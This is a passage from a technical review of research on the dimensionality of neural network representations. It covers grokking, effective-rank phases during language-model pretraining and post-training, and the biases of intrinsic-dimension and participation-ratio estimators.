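Mehendale and Chopra tested low rank more directly by limiting the rank of weight matrices from the start of training. They wrote a matrix as the product of two others that share a small dimension, which caps its rank. Splitting a matrix this way changes how it learns even without a cap, so they included a full-rank split matrix as a control.

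| First-layer weights of the MLP | Average steps to generalize |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 12,483 |
| Split matrix, no cap | 1,667 |
| Split matrix, rank at most 64 | 2,450 |
| Split matrix, rank at most 32 | 4,133 |
| Split matrix, rank at most 16 | No generalization within 100,000 steps |

The control shows that splitting the matrix sped up learning and that the cap of 32 slowed it, although the two together were still three times as fast as the ordinary matrix. In the transformer, caps of 32, 24 and 16 on one weight matrix did not make the model generalize earlier, even though the final solution needed only about 13 of that matrix's directions. Caps on the embedding matrix stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalizing. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking but does not cause it.

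That conclusion applies best to weights. Kazanskii's penalty, which acted on representations, also worked less well when it began very early. Low dimensionality could hinder a network before it begins to form a solution and help it afterward.

Truong and colleagues tried the opposite intervention, mixing representations during training to keep the entropy high. This delayed grokking by an average of 5,020 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to match their size in ordinary runs, the delay was 8,304 steps, so a change in total weight size does not explain the delay. Mixing could still slow learning in other ways, for instance by blurring information that the last layer needs.

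### What a warning signal would need

A measure would need a stable lead time and few false alarms to warn that a network is about to generalize. The halving of the participation ratio that Kazanskii reports does not have a stable lead time. It came about 264,000 steps before generalization in ordinary training but only 2,000–3,000 steps before it with the penalty.

Truong and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the time left before a network groks from how far its entropy is above a threshold. The formula's average error was 4.1%, and its predictions came an average of 12,370 steps ahead, but the 95% prediction interval extended 6,000 steps in either direction. The threshold also depended on the task. It was 0.609 for modular arithmetic and 0.655 for combining permutations. To find the threshold for a new task, researchers would first have to watch some networks grok.

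The 1,020 steps between crossing the threshold and reaching 99% accuracy may also be too few to count as advance notice. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, test accuracy took roughly 740–960 steps to rise from about 60% to 95%.

False alarms are harder to assess because many studies include few runs that fail to generalize. Truong and colleagues saw the entropy collapse in MLPs that never grokked, and describe the collapse as necessary but not sufficient for grokking. All ten of their main transformer runs grokked after crossing the threshold, but with so few runs the true rate could be as low as 69%. Kazanskii excluded the one ordinary run that never generalized from the analysis of lead times.

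Mehendale and Chopra show why it matters to test proposed warnings of generalization on networks that never generalize. They tested another such warning, a measure of how closely a network's weights resemble single waves. It rose before generalization in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that did not and in all five MLPs trained on random labels, which had no rule to learn.

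*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) reports a difference between successful and failed runs that appears 100–200 passes through the training data before generalization. However, its "dimension" describes how disturbances spread through gradients, not how representations vary.

How far weight rank fell distinguished the outcomes better. After step 4,000, the effective rank of the weight matrix that Mehendale and Chopra tracked fell by about 60% in transformers that generalized and by 15–23% in those that only memorized. But nearly two-thirds of the main drop came after test accuracy had reached 95%, so most of it came too late to give advance warning of generalization.

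## Evidence from language models followed through training

A network trained on modular addition has one rule to learn, but a language model learns many things, from spelling to arithmetic, at different times. Learning one of them could raise the model's dimensionality while learning another lowers it.

Language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adapt it to follow instructions or solve problems. Most companies release only the finished model, but a few projects also publish checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The most widely studied checkpoints come from Pythia, by the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, by the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers can use them to compare the dimensionality of a model's representations with its abilities at each saved point in training.

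### Collapse, expansion and contraction

Li and colleagues followed Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters through training. At each checkpoint, they gave the model about 15,000 passages of web text and collected the last layer's vector for the final token of each passage. They then computed the effective rank and the power-law exponent α from these vectors.

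The models' loss, which measures their error in predicting the next token, fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. It collapsed at the start, while the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) was still increasing. The models then produced repetitive text unrelated to the prompt. The effective rank next grew two- to threefold, and later contracted as the variance concentrated in the leading directions. The exponent α moved in the opposite direction, as expected.

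This sequence appeared in both model families and in layers throughout the networks, regardless of which or how many texts the researchers used. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of another expansion and contraction late in training, so there may be more than three phases.

### What improves in each phase

To find out what the Pythia models were learning, Li and colleagues compared their predictions with a kind of lookup table. For each token, the table finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and counts what followed it there. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, 89% of these runs were at most five tokens long, so agreement with the table shows how closely a model reproduces short word sequences from its training data. Agreement rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

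Accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, most of the improvement came suddenly, after agreement with the table had levelled off. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from memorizing short sequences to using information from longer stretches of text.

The link between expansion and short sequences is fairly direct, but the link between contraction and longer context is less certain. Trivia questions test recall of facts, which a model can memorize from passages that word them differently. The lookup table matches only exact sequences, so it would not detect this kind of memorization. The jump on TriviaQA could therefore come from storing more facts as well as from better use of context.

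Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated with effective rank at between −0.64 and −0.89 in five Pythia models and at −0.62 in the smaller OLMo-2 model. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Accuracy also improved while the rank was rising, so the sign of the overall correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, and any quantity that changes steadily late in training, such as loss, will correlate with accuracy. The study does not test whether effective rank predicts accuracy better than loss does. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

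### A toy model of the contraction

Li and colleagues also built a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. It multiplies an input by one matrix to get a d-dimensional representation, then multiplies this by a second matrix to get a score for each possible token. Training minimizes cross-entropy, the same loss language models use.

In this model, frequent tokens are learned first, and each direction of the representation grows in proportion to its current size:

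dσᵢ/dt = gᵢσᵢ

Here σᵢ is the singular value for direction i, and its square is proportional to the variance when the data are centred. The growth rate gᵢ depends on how much of the remaining prediction error lies along that direction.

Early in training, the representations of frequent tokens separate. The representation space then expands as the model becomes more confident about these tokens, and the effective rank rises. Finally, the rare tokens begin to separate. No unused directions are left, so they share the existing ones, and the model encodes more and more in the leading direction. In the simulation, the largest eigenvalue began to outgrow the second after about 200 steps, and the effective rank fell.

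Growth of each singular value in proportion to its size does not by itself lower the effective rank. If every gᵢ were equal, all the singular values would grow by the same percentage and the normalized spectrum would not change. The ratio σ₁/σ₂ grows only when g₁ is larger than g₂, so the contraction also requires more of the remaining error to lie along the leading direction.

The contraction occurred only when some tokens were more frequent than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. When all tokens were equally frequent, the effective rank kept rising. It also kept rising when four tokens were represented in three dimensions, which is enough to place them at equal distances, as in the tetrahedron described earlier. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error also removed the contraction. Real language models meet both conditions, because word frequencies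 are very uneven and a vocabulary has many more tokens than a layer has units.

This result helps explain why the contraction appears in so many models, but weakens the case that contraction is a sign of abstraction. The analysis assumes that all inputs are mutually perpendicular, so training on some of them does not help the model represent a new one. The contraction can therefore arise in a system that has nothing to generalize. Uneven frequencies and a narrow layer might cause it in a language model even if the model is learning nothing abstract. The toy model is also linear, and Li and colleagues leave the extension to real transformers for future work.

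### Removing the largest directions

If the contraction improves a model by moving useful information into the leading principal directions, removing those directions should greatly reduce performance. Li and colleagues tested SciQ accuracy with those directions removed, and again with only those directions kept.

| Model | All directions | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 | Without the top 10 | Without the top 50 |
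|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 22.5% | 31.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% | 89.3% | 90.6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 19.9% | 32.6% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% | 96.6% | 97.0% |

With only the top ten directions, the models did no better than the 25% expected from guessing, and with the top 50 they did slightly better. Removing the same directions changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

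Li and colleagues conclude that the models need the full spectrum, and that measures such as effective rank are therefore better than counts of the leading directions. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that 50 directions are not enough. It does not show how many others the models need, or which ones.

The models also answered SciQ questions equally well without the dominant directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the contraction helps by concentrating information in them. The information the models used must also be available in directions with less variance. Effective rank and the participation ratio both give more weight to high-variance directions, so they could change considerably because of directions that a particular skill does not need.

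### A peak in the middle layers

Dimensionality also changes from layer to layer within a trained model. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured intrinsic dimension in every layer of five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran the models on 20-token excerpts from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts, and estimated dimension with the extension of TwoNN to more distant neighbours.

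Although every layer had 4,096 units, the intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. It peaked in the middle of the network. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

The peak in intrinsic dimension seems to depend on what the models have learned. It was much lower when the words were in random order, was absent in untrained models, and grew as Pythia trained. Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers on each layer. Around the start of the peak, the classifiers became worse at identifying a sentence's length or the words it contained. Within the peak, their accuracy on grammar and meaning, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, reached or nearly reached its maximum. Linear classifiers for toxic comments and for the sentiment of film reviews also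 reached their final accuracy there.

Models tended to predict the next token better when their peak in dimensionality began at an earlier layer. Across 15 model and text collection pairs, the correlation between the layer where the peak began and the model's prediction error was 0.65 (p = 0.01). Higher peaks also tended to go with lower error, but this correlation was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). The 15 points come from only five models, so they are not independent. Three of them come from OPT, whose late peak could account for much of the first correlation.

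This study and the one by Li and colleagues both examined Pythia-6.9B. Intrinsic dimension grew over training in all layers, while effective rank rose and then fell. The two studies used different texts, but both results could hold even on the same texts. A cloud of points can become more intricate locally, which raises its intrinsic dimension, while more of its overall variance falls along a few straight directions.

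### Word order and surface variety

Linear and intrinsic dimension also respond differently to meaning. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) generated 17-word English sentences from a template with 12 slots. Each slot had its own list of 50 words, such as jobs, animals or colours. In the most varied dataset, they filled every slot independently. In the others, they drew the words for two, three or four neighbouring slots together, leaving six, four or three independent choices. They also made a copy of each dataset with the same words in random order.

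Intrinsic dimension was measured with TwoNN, and linear dimension as the number of principal directions needed for 99% of the variance. Linear dimension grew in proportion to model width and reached the thousands, while intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens at every width. Both dimensions rose with the number of independent choices. Shuffling the words lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear one.

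To measure surface variety, Lee and colleagues compressed each dataset with gzip, a program that detects repeated strings but not meaning. Compressed size correlated with linear dimension in seven of nine models, with coefficients between 0.86 and 1.0. The two exceptions were small Pythia models. Intrinsic dimension did not correlate significantly with compressed size in any of the nine. Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects a text's form and intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning.

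The difference developed during training. In Pythia models of three sizes, the intrinsic dimension fell sharply before about step 1,000, and accuracy on language and reasoning tests began to rise at about the same time. The number of independent choices also stopped having much effect on the intrinsic dimension of shuffled sentences, but for sentences in normal order, the intrinsic dimension still differed by about 25 between the most and least varied datasets.

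The sharp fall is not specific to meaning, because it also occurred with shuffled sentences and with the linear measure. The difference between normal and shuffled text is better evidence of a link to meaning, but shuffled text is also unlike almost everything the models were trained on, and unfamiliarity alone might lower its intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension also does not literally count the choices behind a sentence, since the gap is 25 and the template offers only 12 choices.

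Comparisons between kinds of text require particular care because the number of different words in a sample can affect its intrinsic dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) found that nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in ordinary text, but a lower one when both samples contained the same number of different words.

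### Last-layer dimension and accuracy

Ansuini and colleagues had linked a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer of image networks to fewer errors. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) looked for the same relationship in 28 language models answering multiple-choice questions.

In the LLaMA family, models with a lower last-layer dimension were more accurate, but the strength of the correlation varied widely between sets of questions. As with image networks, the advantage of low dimensionality disappeared when the analysis covered only models that could already do the task, in this case all those that beat a baseline accuracy. Joshi and colleagues therefore call last-layer dimension a very weak proxy for how well a model generalizes.

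The last-layer dimension also fell when the prompt included more worked examples. These examples do not change the model's weights, so a lower dimension can reflect the prompt as well as training.

### How post-training changes the rank

Li and colleagues measured effective rank during the post-training of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 3.1. It had three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce example responses to instructions.
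- Preference tuning, by a method called direct preference optimization, trained it on pairs of responses to favour the one that people preferred.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

The effective rank rose steadily in the first two stages and fell steadily in the third. Li and colleagues point to a mathematical similarity between preference tuning and contrastive learning, which trains image networks to separate matching from non-matching pairs and also raises the dimensionality of their representations.

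They connect the rise in dimensionality during supervised fine-tuning with a loss of robustness. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on a set of conversations published by Anthropic. The longer a checkpoint had been pretrained, the better it predicted new conversations from that set after fine-tuning. Its predictions on a different set, AlpacaFarm, stayed about the same or became slightly worse. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare the two versions' answers to general instructions. The version trained on Anthropic's conversations won 14% of the comparisons for an early checkpoint and 9% for a late one.

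The later checkpoints had a higher effective rank, but they also differed in everything else that longer pretraining changes. The experiment compared starting points with different ranks and did not test whether the rise in rank during fine-tuning makes a model less robust. To test that, researchers would have to limit the rise while keeping the starting model and training data the same.

For reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues tested the model on problems from a 2023 mathematics competition. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. To estimate this rate, they generated N = 512 answers to each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and computed

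pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

which they then averaged over the problems. As before, C(N, k) counts the ways to choose k items from N. If a model solves a problem in only 2 of 512 attempts, the estimated chance of success is about 6% with 16 attempts and 75% with 256. Large values of k therefore give credit for solutions that a model finds only rarely.

After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better than its starting point when allowed 16 attempts but worse when allowed 256. It had become more reliable but less varied. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. The evidence comes from one model that went through the three stages in a fixed order, so it cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of being the last stage.

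### Weights that keep their spectrum

A study of weights seems at first to contradict these changes. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, examined the post-training of models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A weight matrix's singular values, together called its spectrum, measure how strongly it maps particular directions of its input to particular directions of its output. The study compared these values before and after each stage of post-training, and the cosine similarity between the two lists was above 0.9999 every time. This measure mostly reflects the largest singular values and ignores changes in overall scale, but it rules out a major reshaping of the spectrum.

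Qi and colleagues then removed the part of each update that changed the strengths of existing routes, keeping the part that reconnected the routes and the part that used directions outside them. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had improved mathematics scores by at least one point, the resulting model scored within 4.3 points of the fully post-trained one. The exception was a small model trained to imitate a much larger one. Its score fell by 20.3 points, and it often kept changing its approach without reaching an answer.

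The dimensionality of representations can change a lot even when the weight spectrum stays the same. Suppose a layer's inputs have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and its two routes have strengths 2 and 1, which multiply variance by 4 and 1. If the stronger route acts on the higher-variance direction, the outputs have variances 16 and 1, and their participation ratio is about 1.1. If the routes swap inputs, both output variances are 4 and the participation ratio is 2. The weight spectrum is the same in both cases. Monitoring only the weight spectrum during post-training could therefore miss a large change in the representations.

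### A fall caused by forgetting

Lower dimensionality can also mean that a model is losing abilities. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast time series (measurements taken at regular intervals). During training, they measured the effective rank of the model's representations of both time series and ordinary text, averaged over its 28 layers.

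During the same training, the effective rank fell for both a skill that the model was losing and one that it was gaining. On text, it fell from about 165 to about 25 as the model's predictions became worse. On time series, it fell from about 50 to about 27 as forecasts improved.

The average also hid differences between layers. On time series, the rank rose in the middle layers and fell in the early and late ones. In a network with the same architecture, trained from random weights, the rank fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps in almost every layer. The pretrained model forecast more accurately, even though its representations were spread over more directions.

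### Does dimensionality forecast skills better than loss?

Dimensionality would be most useful for monitoring if it revealed something about a model's abilities that its loss did not. In the closest test, *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four copies of a 254-million-parameter model on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One copy started from random weights. Each of the other three had first been trained on a different kind of artificial data: sequences of matching brackets, algorithmic tasks such as sorting, or logical derivations.

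The effective rank rose and later fell in all four models, much as it did in Pythia and OLMo-2. The table compares the finished models by perplexity (a form of loss, so lower is better) and by average accuracy on 17 simple skills, such as changing the form of a word or finding a fact in a passage.

| First trained on | Perplexity | Accuracy on 17 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.183 | 77.3% |
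| Algorithmic tasks | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Matching brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The last two models had the same perplexity but differed by 7.1 percentage points in accuracy. The model trained on logic was the most skilled of the four and had the lowest effective rank during the contraction, so effective rank identified the most skilled model when perplexity could not.

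This is one success among four models, each trained once on the full amount of text. Training on logic may have taught the model useful operations and separately lowered its rank, in which case rank would not be informative about models trained in other ways. The comparison also covers only the 17 skills on which at least one of the models reached 80% accuracy. A stronger test would measure effective rank before the skills appear and check whether it improves on a forecast made from loss alone.

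Another approach compares skills by the activity they produce in the model. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals. For each task, they averaged each model's activity just before its correct answers to get a task vector.

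Tasks with similar vectors tended to improve at similar times. To test this, Liu and colleagues withheld the accuracy curve of one combined task and estimated it from the other tasks' curves, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. On average, the estimated curves explained 68–84% of the variation in the real ones, depending on the model.

This is more detailed than anything yet shown for dimensionality, because it concerns particular skills. But it is not a forecast, because the estimate for each training step uses the other tasks' accuracy at that same step, and the withheld task's vector comes from prompts that the model already answers correctly. The method can fill in a missing curve, but it could not be used to predict that a model was about to acquire a skill for the first time. Effective rank can at least be computed before a model has the skill. No study described here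 compares the two methods on the same training runs.

### Skills that appear in some runs and not others

Forecasting would be easier if every model learned skills in the same order. Liu and colleagues recorded when each task first reached 80% accuracy and compared the order between models. The correlation averaged 0.81 over all 45 pairs of models and was never below 0.64. Models usually learned a combined task no earlier than its parts, but in 22 of 76 cases they learned it before at least one part.

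The agreement was much weaker when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best accuracy. Tasks that a model never learned also tied for last in its ranking, so part of the agreement may come from tasks that were too hard for all the models.

These comparisons involve different models, and a similar average order does not mean that any given skill will appear at the expected point in training. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the data, can also have different outcomes. In Kazanskii's grokking experiments, four of five ordinary runs on modular addition generalized and the fifth never did.

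If a skill appears in half of a set of training runs that differ only in random seed, dimensionality can predict which runs will acquire the skill only if it differs between the two halves before accuracy does. The expansion and contraction that Li and colleagues observed appear regularly in models of very different sizes, so they may not help predict a skill that depends on the seed. Testing whether dimensionality can predict such a skill would take many pretraining runs with different seeds, but the studies of effective rank described here mostly follow a single run of each model.

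## What the estimates track and what they miss

Comparing checkpoints is informative only if a change in measured dimensionality comes from what the model has learned. The estimator, the sample size and the choice of inputs can also change the measurement. A model can learn something important while its measured dimensionality barely changes.

### A rise that theory rules out

Estimates of intrinsic dimension usually rise in a network's early layers and fall in later ones. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that in nearly all networks the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next.

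Their proof uses the pointwise dimension, which is what TwoNN and its extension to more distant neighbours aim to estimate. Let μ(r) be the share of the data within distance r of a given point. The dimension at that point is

d = limit of ln μ(r) / ln r as r shrinks to zero

As in the derivation of TwoNN, halving a small r divides the share by 2^d in d dimensions.

A map is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that the map never makes the distance between two points more than L times larger. All points within r of the original point then land within L·r of its image, so the ball of radius L·r around the image holds at least the share μ(r). The logarithms of small numbers are negative, so a larger share means a smaller ratio, and the ratio at the image is at most

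ln μ(r) / (ln r + ln L)

As r shrinks, the magnitude of ln r grows without limit, so the constant ln L becomes negligible. A Lipschitz map therefore cannot raise the dimension, though it can lower it, for example by flattening a sheet into a line.

Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, normalization and residual connections are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Self-attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded, so for transformers the result holds on a bounded set of inputs. The proof does not cover operations that switch abruptly, such as keeping only the k largest values.

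Schulte and Rügamer nevertheless found the familiar early rise in estimated dimensionality in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text. They also found it in image networks, even for photographs of a single class, so the rise does not come from mixing classes that lie on separate surfaces.

Researchers already knew that these estimators underestimate high dimensions. They usually treat the estimates as lower bounds and compare them anyway, which works if the error stays about the same across layers. If an estimate rises from one layer to the next when the true dimension cannot, the error must differ between those layers.

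### Why text has dimension zero

For language models the mismatch is even larger. A vocabulary is finite and every prompt has a finite length, so all possible prompts could be listed in a sequence. In a given layer, a deterministic model maps each prompt to a single point, which has some probability c above zero. Every ball around that point, however small, contains at least probability c. As the ball shrinks, the numerator of the ratio therefore stays near ln c while the denominator grows without limit. The dimension is thus zero in every layer and at every checkpoint, although estimators typically give values in the tens.

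Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this result to images. They regard a digital photograph as a limited-precision approximation to light, which varies continuously, whereas words have no smooth path between them. But any collection of digital photographs is also finite, so the difference depends on what one takes the data to approximate. The zero result therefore mostly shows that a definition based on infinitely small distances is of little use for text.

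Estimators use the distances between neighbouring points in a sample, so they can miss directions in which the data varies much less than those distances. If 1,000 points are scattered over a strip one metre long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide, neighbours are roughly a millimetre apart. The width hardly affects their distances, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1. If a linear layer then stretches the strip into a square, TwoNN gives about 2. The true dimension is 2 throughout, and the estimate rises only because the layer has made the strip wider.

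The brightness experiment by Ansuini and colleagues fits this account. When the early layers reduced the differences in brightness, they made existing dimensions large enough to affect the distances between neighbours, rather than creating new ones.

### What the estimates follow instead

Schulte and Rügamer traced the rise to the distances themselves. TwoNN's estimate is approximately

d ≈ 1 / (average of ln(r₂/r₁))

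so it increases as the ratio of the two distances approaches 1. In the early layers of the language models, representations of different prompts moved apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If the two nearest neighbours lie at distances 1 and 1.1, for example, the formula gives about 10. Adding 1 to both distances gives 2 and 2.1, and the estimate doubles to about 20. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell.

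Layer size cannot explain this pattern, because every layer of these language models has 4,096 units. The average angle between representations cannot explain it either, because it changed little from layer to layer. Vector length grew along with neighbour distances in the language models, but it tended to shrink in convolutional image networks, where the estimates still rose in the early layers.

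The entropy of the spectrum, which is the logarithm of the effective rank, matched the intrinsic-dimension estimates more closely, rising and falling across the layers much as they did in language models and in both kinds of image network. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates mainly reflect how evenly variance spreads over straight directions. On this view, the peak in the middle layers of language models is real but is mislabeled as a peak in intrinsic dimension.

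The evidence for this conclusion is that the curves look alike, and Schulte and Rügamer leave a formal link to future work. The match is also across the layers of finished models, whereas over the training of Pythia-6.9B, intrinsic dimension grew while effective rank rose and then fell. Shuffling the words of a sentence also lowered intrinsic dimension but raised a count of principal directions. Neighbour distances must therefore contain some information that these linear measures miss.

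### Whether checkpoints remain comparable

The theorem allows a layer's intrinsic dimension to rise between checkpoints. A network computes layer 10 from layer 9, but it does not compute layer 10 at step 2,000 from layer 10 at step 1,000. At both steps, layer 10 is a function of the same inputs. The dimension of those inputs limits the layer's dimension, but within that limit it can rise or fall during training. The drops in intrinsic dimension seen during grokking and early in language-model training are therefore consistent with the theory.

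The usual interpretation of intrinsic dimension estimates is less secure. An estimate can fall because a representation's coordinates have become more unequal in size, even if it still takes just as many of them to locate the representation. Schulte and Rügamer recommend reporting entropy alongside intrinsic dimension. If both fall, a change in the spectrum may fully explain the drop. If only one falls, the change is in either the local arrangement of points or their overall spread, but not both.

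The inputs also need to stay the same, and even that may not be enough. Osman and colleagues took 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Representations of the same word tend to cluster, so the result depended on whether the estimator's neighbourhoods were smaller or larger than a cluster. With N passages, n different nouns and neighbourhoods of k points, each noun has N/n passages, and the switch begins at

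n = N/k

For k = 128, the formula puts the switch in what the estimate describes at about 78 nouns. With fewer nouns, all the neighbours can share a word, and the estimate describes how context changes that word's representation. With many more, neighbours have to come from other words, and the estimate describes the differences between nouns. Adding nouns lowered the estimate on one side of the switch and raised it on the other. The formula has no fitted parameters, and it matched the location of the switch in all eight models tested.

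The formula depends on the clustering of words, which weakened in the last layers and could also change during training. If it does, the same set of passages might fall on one side of the switch at one checkpoint and on the other side at another. Osman and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

Spectral measures can depend on a single token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) shows that in the middle layers of a language model, the vector for the beginning-of-text token can become far longer than the others. Almost all the variance in that text's token vectors then lies in one direction. If 99 tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, their participation ratio is about 99, and adding one token of length 100 lowers it to about 1.02. Collecting only the last token of each passage, as Li and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

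### Too few inputs or neurons

Even with suitable inputs, a small sample makes the participation ratio too low. For centred representations of equal length, the ratio equals 1 divided by the average squared cosine between pairs of representations. This average includes each representation paired with itself, which gives a cosine of 1. With P inputs, these self-pairs are 1/P of the total. If the representations spread evenly over D directions, the squared cosines of the other pairs average about 1/D. The overall average is therefore close to 1/P + 1/D instead of 1/D.

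Chun and colleagues show that recording only some of the neurons adds a similar term. With P inputs and Q neurons,

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

This approximation assumes that P, Q and the true value are large, and that no inputs or neurons have much stronger responses than others. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, a true value of 50 would give a measured value of about 29.

In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit, so only the number of inputs matters. The formula then gives these measured values:

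| True participation ratio | Measured with 200 inputs | With 2,000 inputs | With 20,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 49 | 50 |
| 100 | 67 | 95 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 667 | 952 |

When checkpoints are measured with the same number of inputs, the bias preserves their order but shrinks the differences between them. With 200 inputs, a tenfold rise in dimensionality from 100 to 1,000 looks like a 2.5-fold rise. If the number of inputs changes between checkpoints, the order can reverse. For example, if dimensionality fell from 100 to 80 while the number of inputs increased from 200 to 2,000, the estimate would rise from 67 to 77.

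Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out every product that pairs an input or a neuron with itself, in both the numerator and the denominator of the participation ratio. In simulations with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected value stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. It was also the most stable estimate on subsets of recordings from mice, macaques and people. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

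Chun and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was much too low in every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and fell after them. This suggests that uncorrected values can show broadly how dimensionality changes across layers even when the values themselves are wrong. The correction revealed finer differences between layers. It applies only to the participation ratio, although Chun and colleagues describe other measures of overall dimensionality as sensitive to sample size too.

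Noise raises the estimated dimensionality of low-dimensional data because it adds a little variance in every direction. Chun and colleagues remove this effect from brain recordings by comparing two showings of each stimulus, as Stringer and colleagues did, but slow drifts that affect both showings remain.

Artificial networks have a similar problem if researchers average each token's representation over a few contexts before measuring. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on reading transformers' internal workings, gives the measured covariance as approximately the true covariance plus σ²/C in every direction, where C is the number of contexts and σ² is the variance of a token's representation across contexts.

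For example, suppose a layer has 1,000 units, the averages truly vary along ten directions with variance 1 each, and σ² is 0.08.

| Contexts per token | Added variance per direction | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 39 | 194 |
| 96 | 0.0008 | 12 | 19 |
| No limit | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The effective rank is affected more because entropy is more sensitive to a long tail of weak directions, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* notes. *Through the Looking Glass* adds that σ² is larger in better models, whose representations depend more on context. A better checkpoint could therefore appear higher-dimensional partly because its averages are noisier.

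### Variance is a poor guide to importance

Even a perfectly measured spectrum would describe only variance, and a network can rely on directions with very little of it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), small networks were trained to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new examples, and both mattered equally to their output.

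*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature about 5%. When the researchers kept only the top two principal directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

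Although the hard feature's direction had little variance, moving the representations along it reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input and left its answers about the easy feature unchanged. This took a smaller shift than reversing the answers about the easy feature did.

Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a complicated feature through several intermediate steps, which spread its variance over more directions. When the researchers taught the hard feature first and counted all the activity related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

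Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, though the networks learned both perfectly. The bias had exceptions. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour even though they learned colour faster, and one combination of training methods slightly favoured the hard feature.

Changes in the spectrum during training are especially hard to interpret. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned that feature, and it grew notably while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. The leading directions can therefore change while the network learns something new, even if the new knowledge is stored elsewhere.

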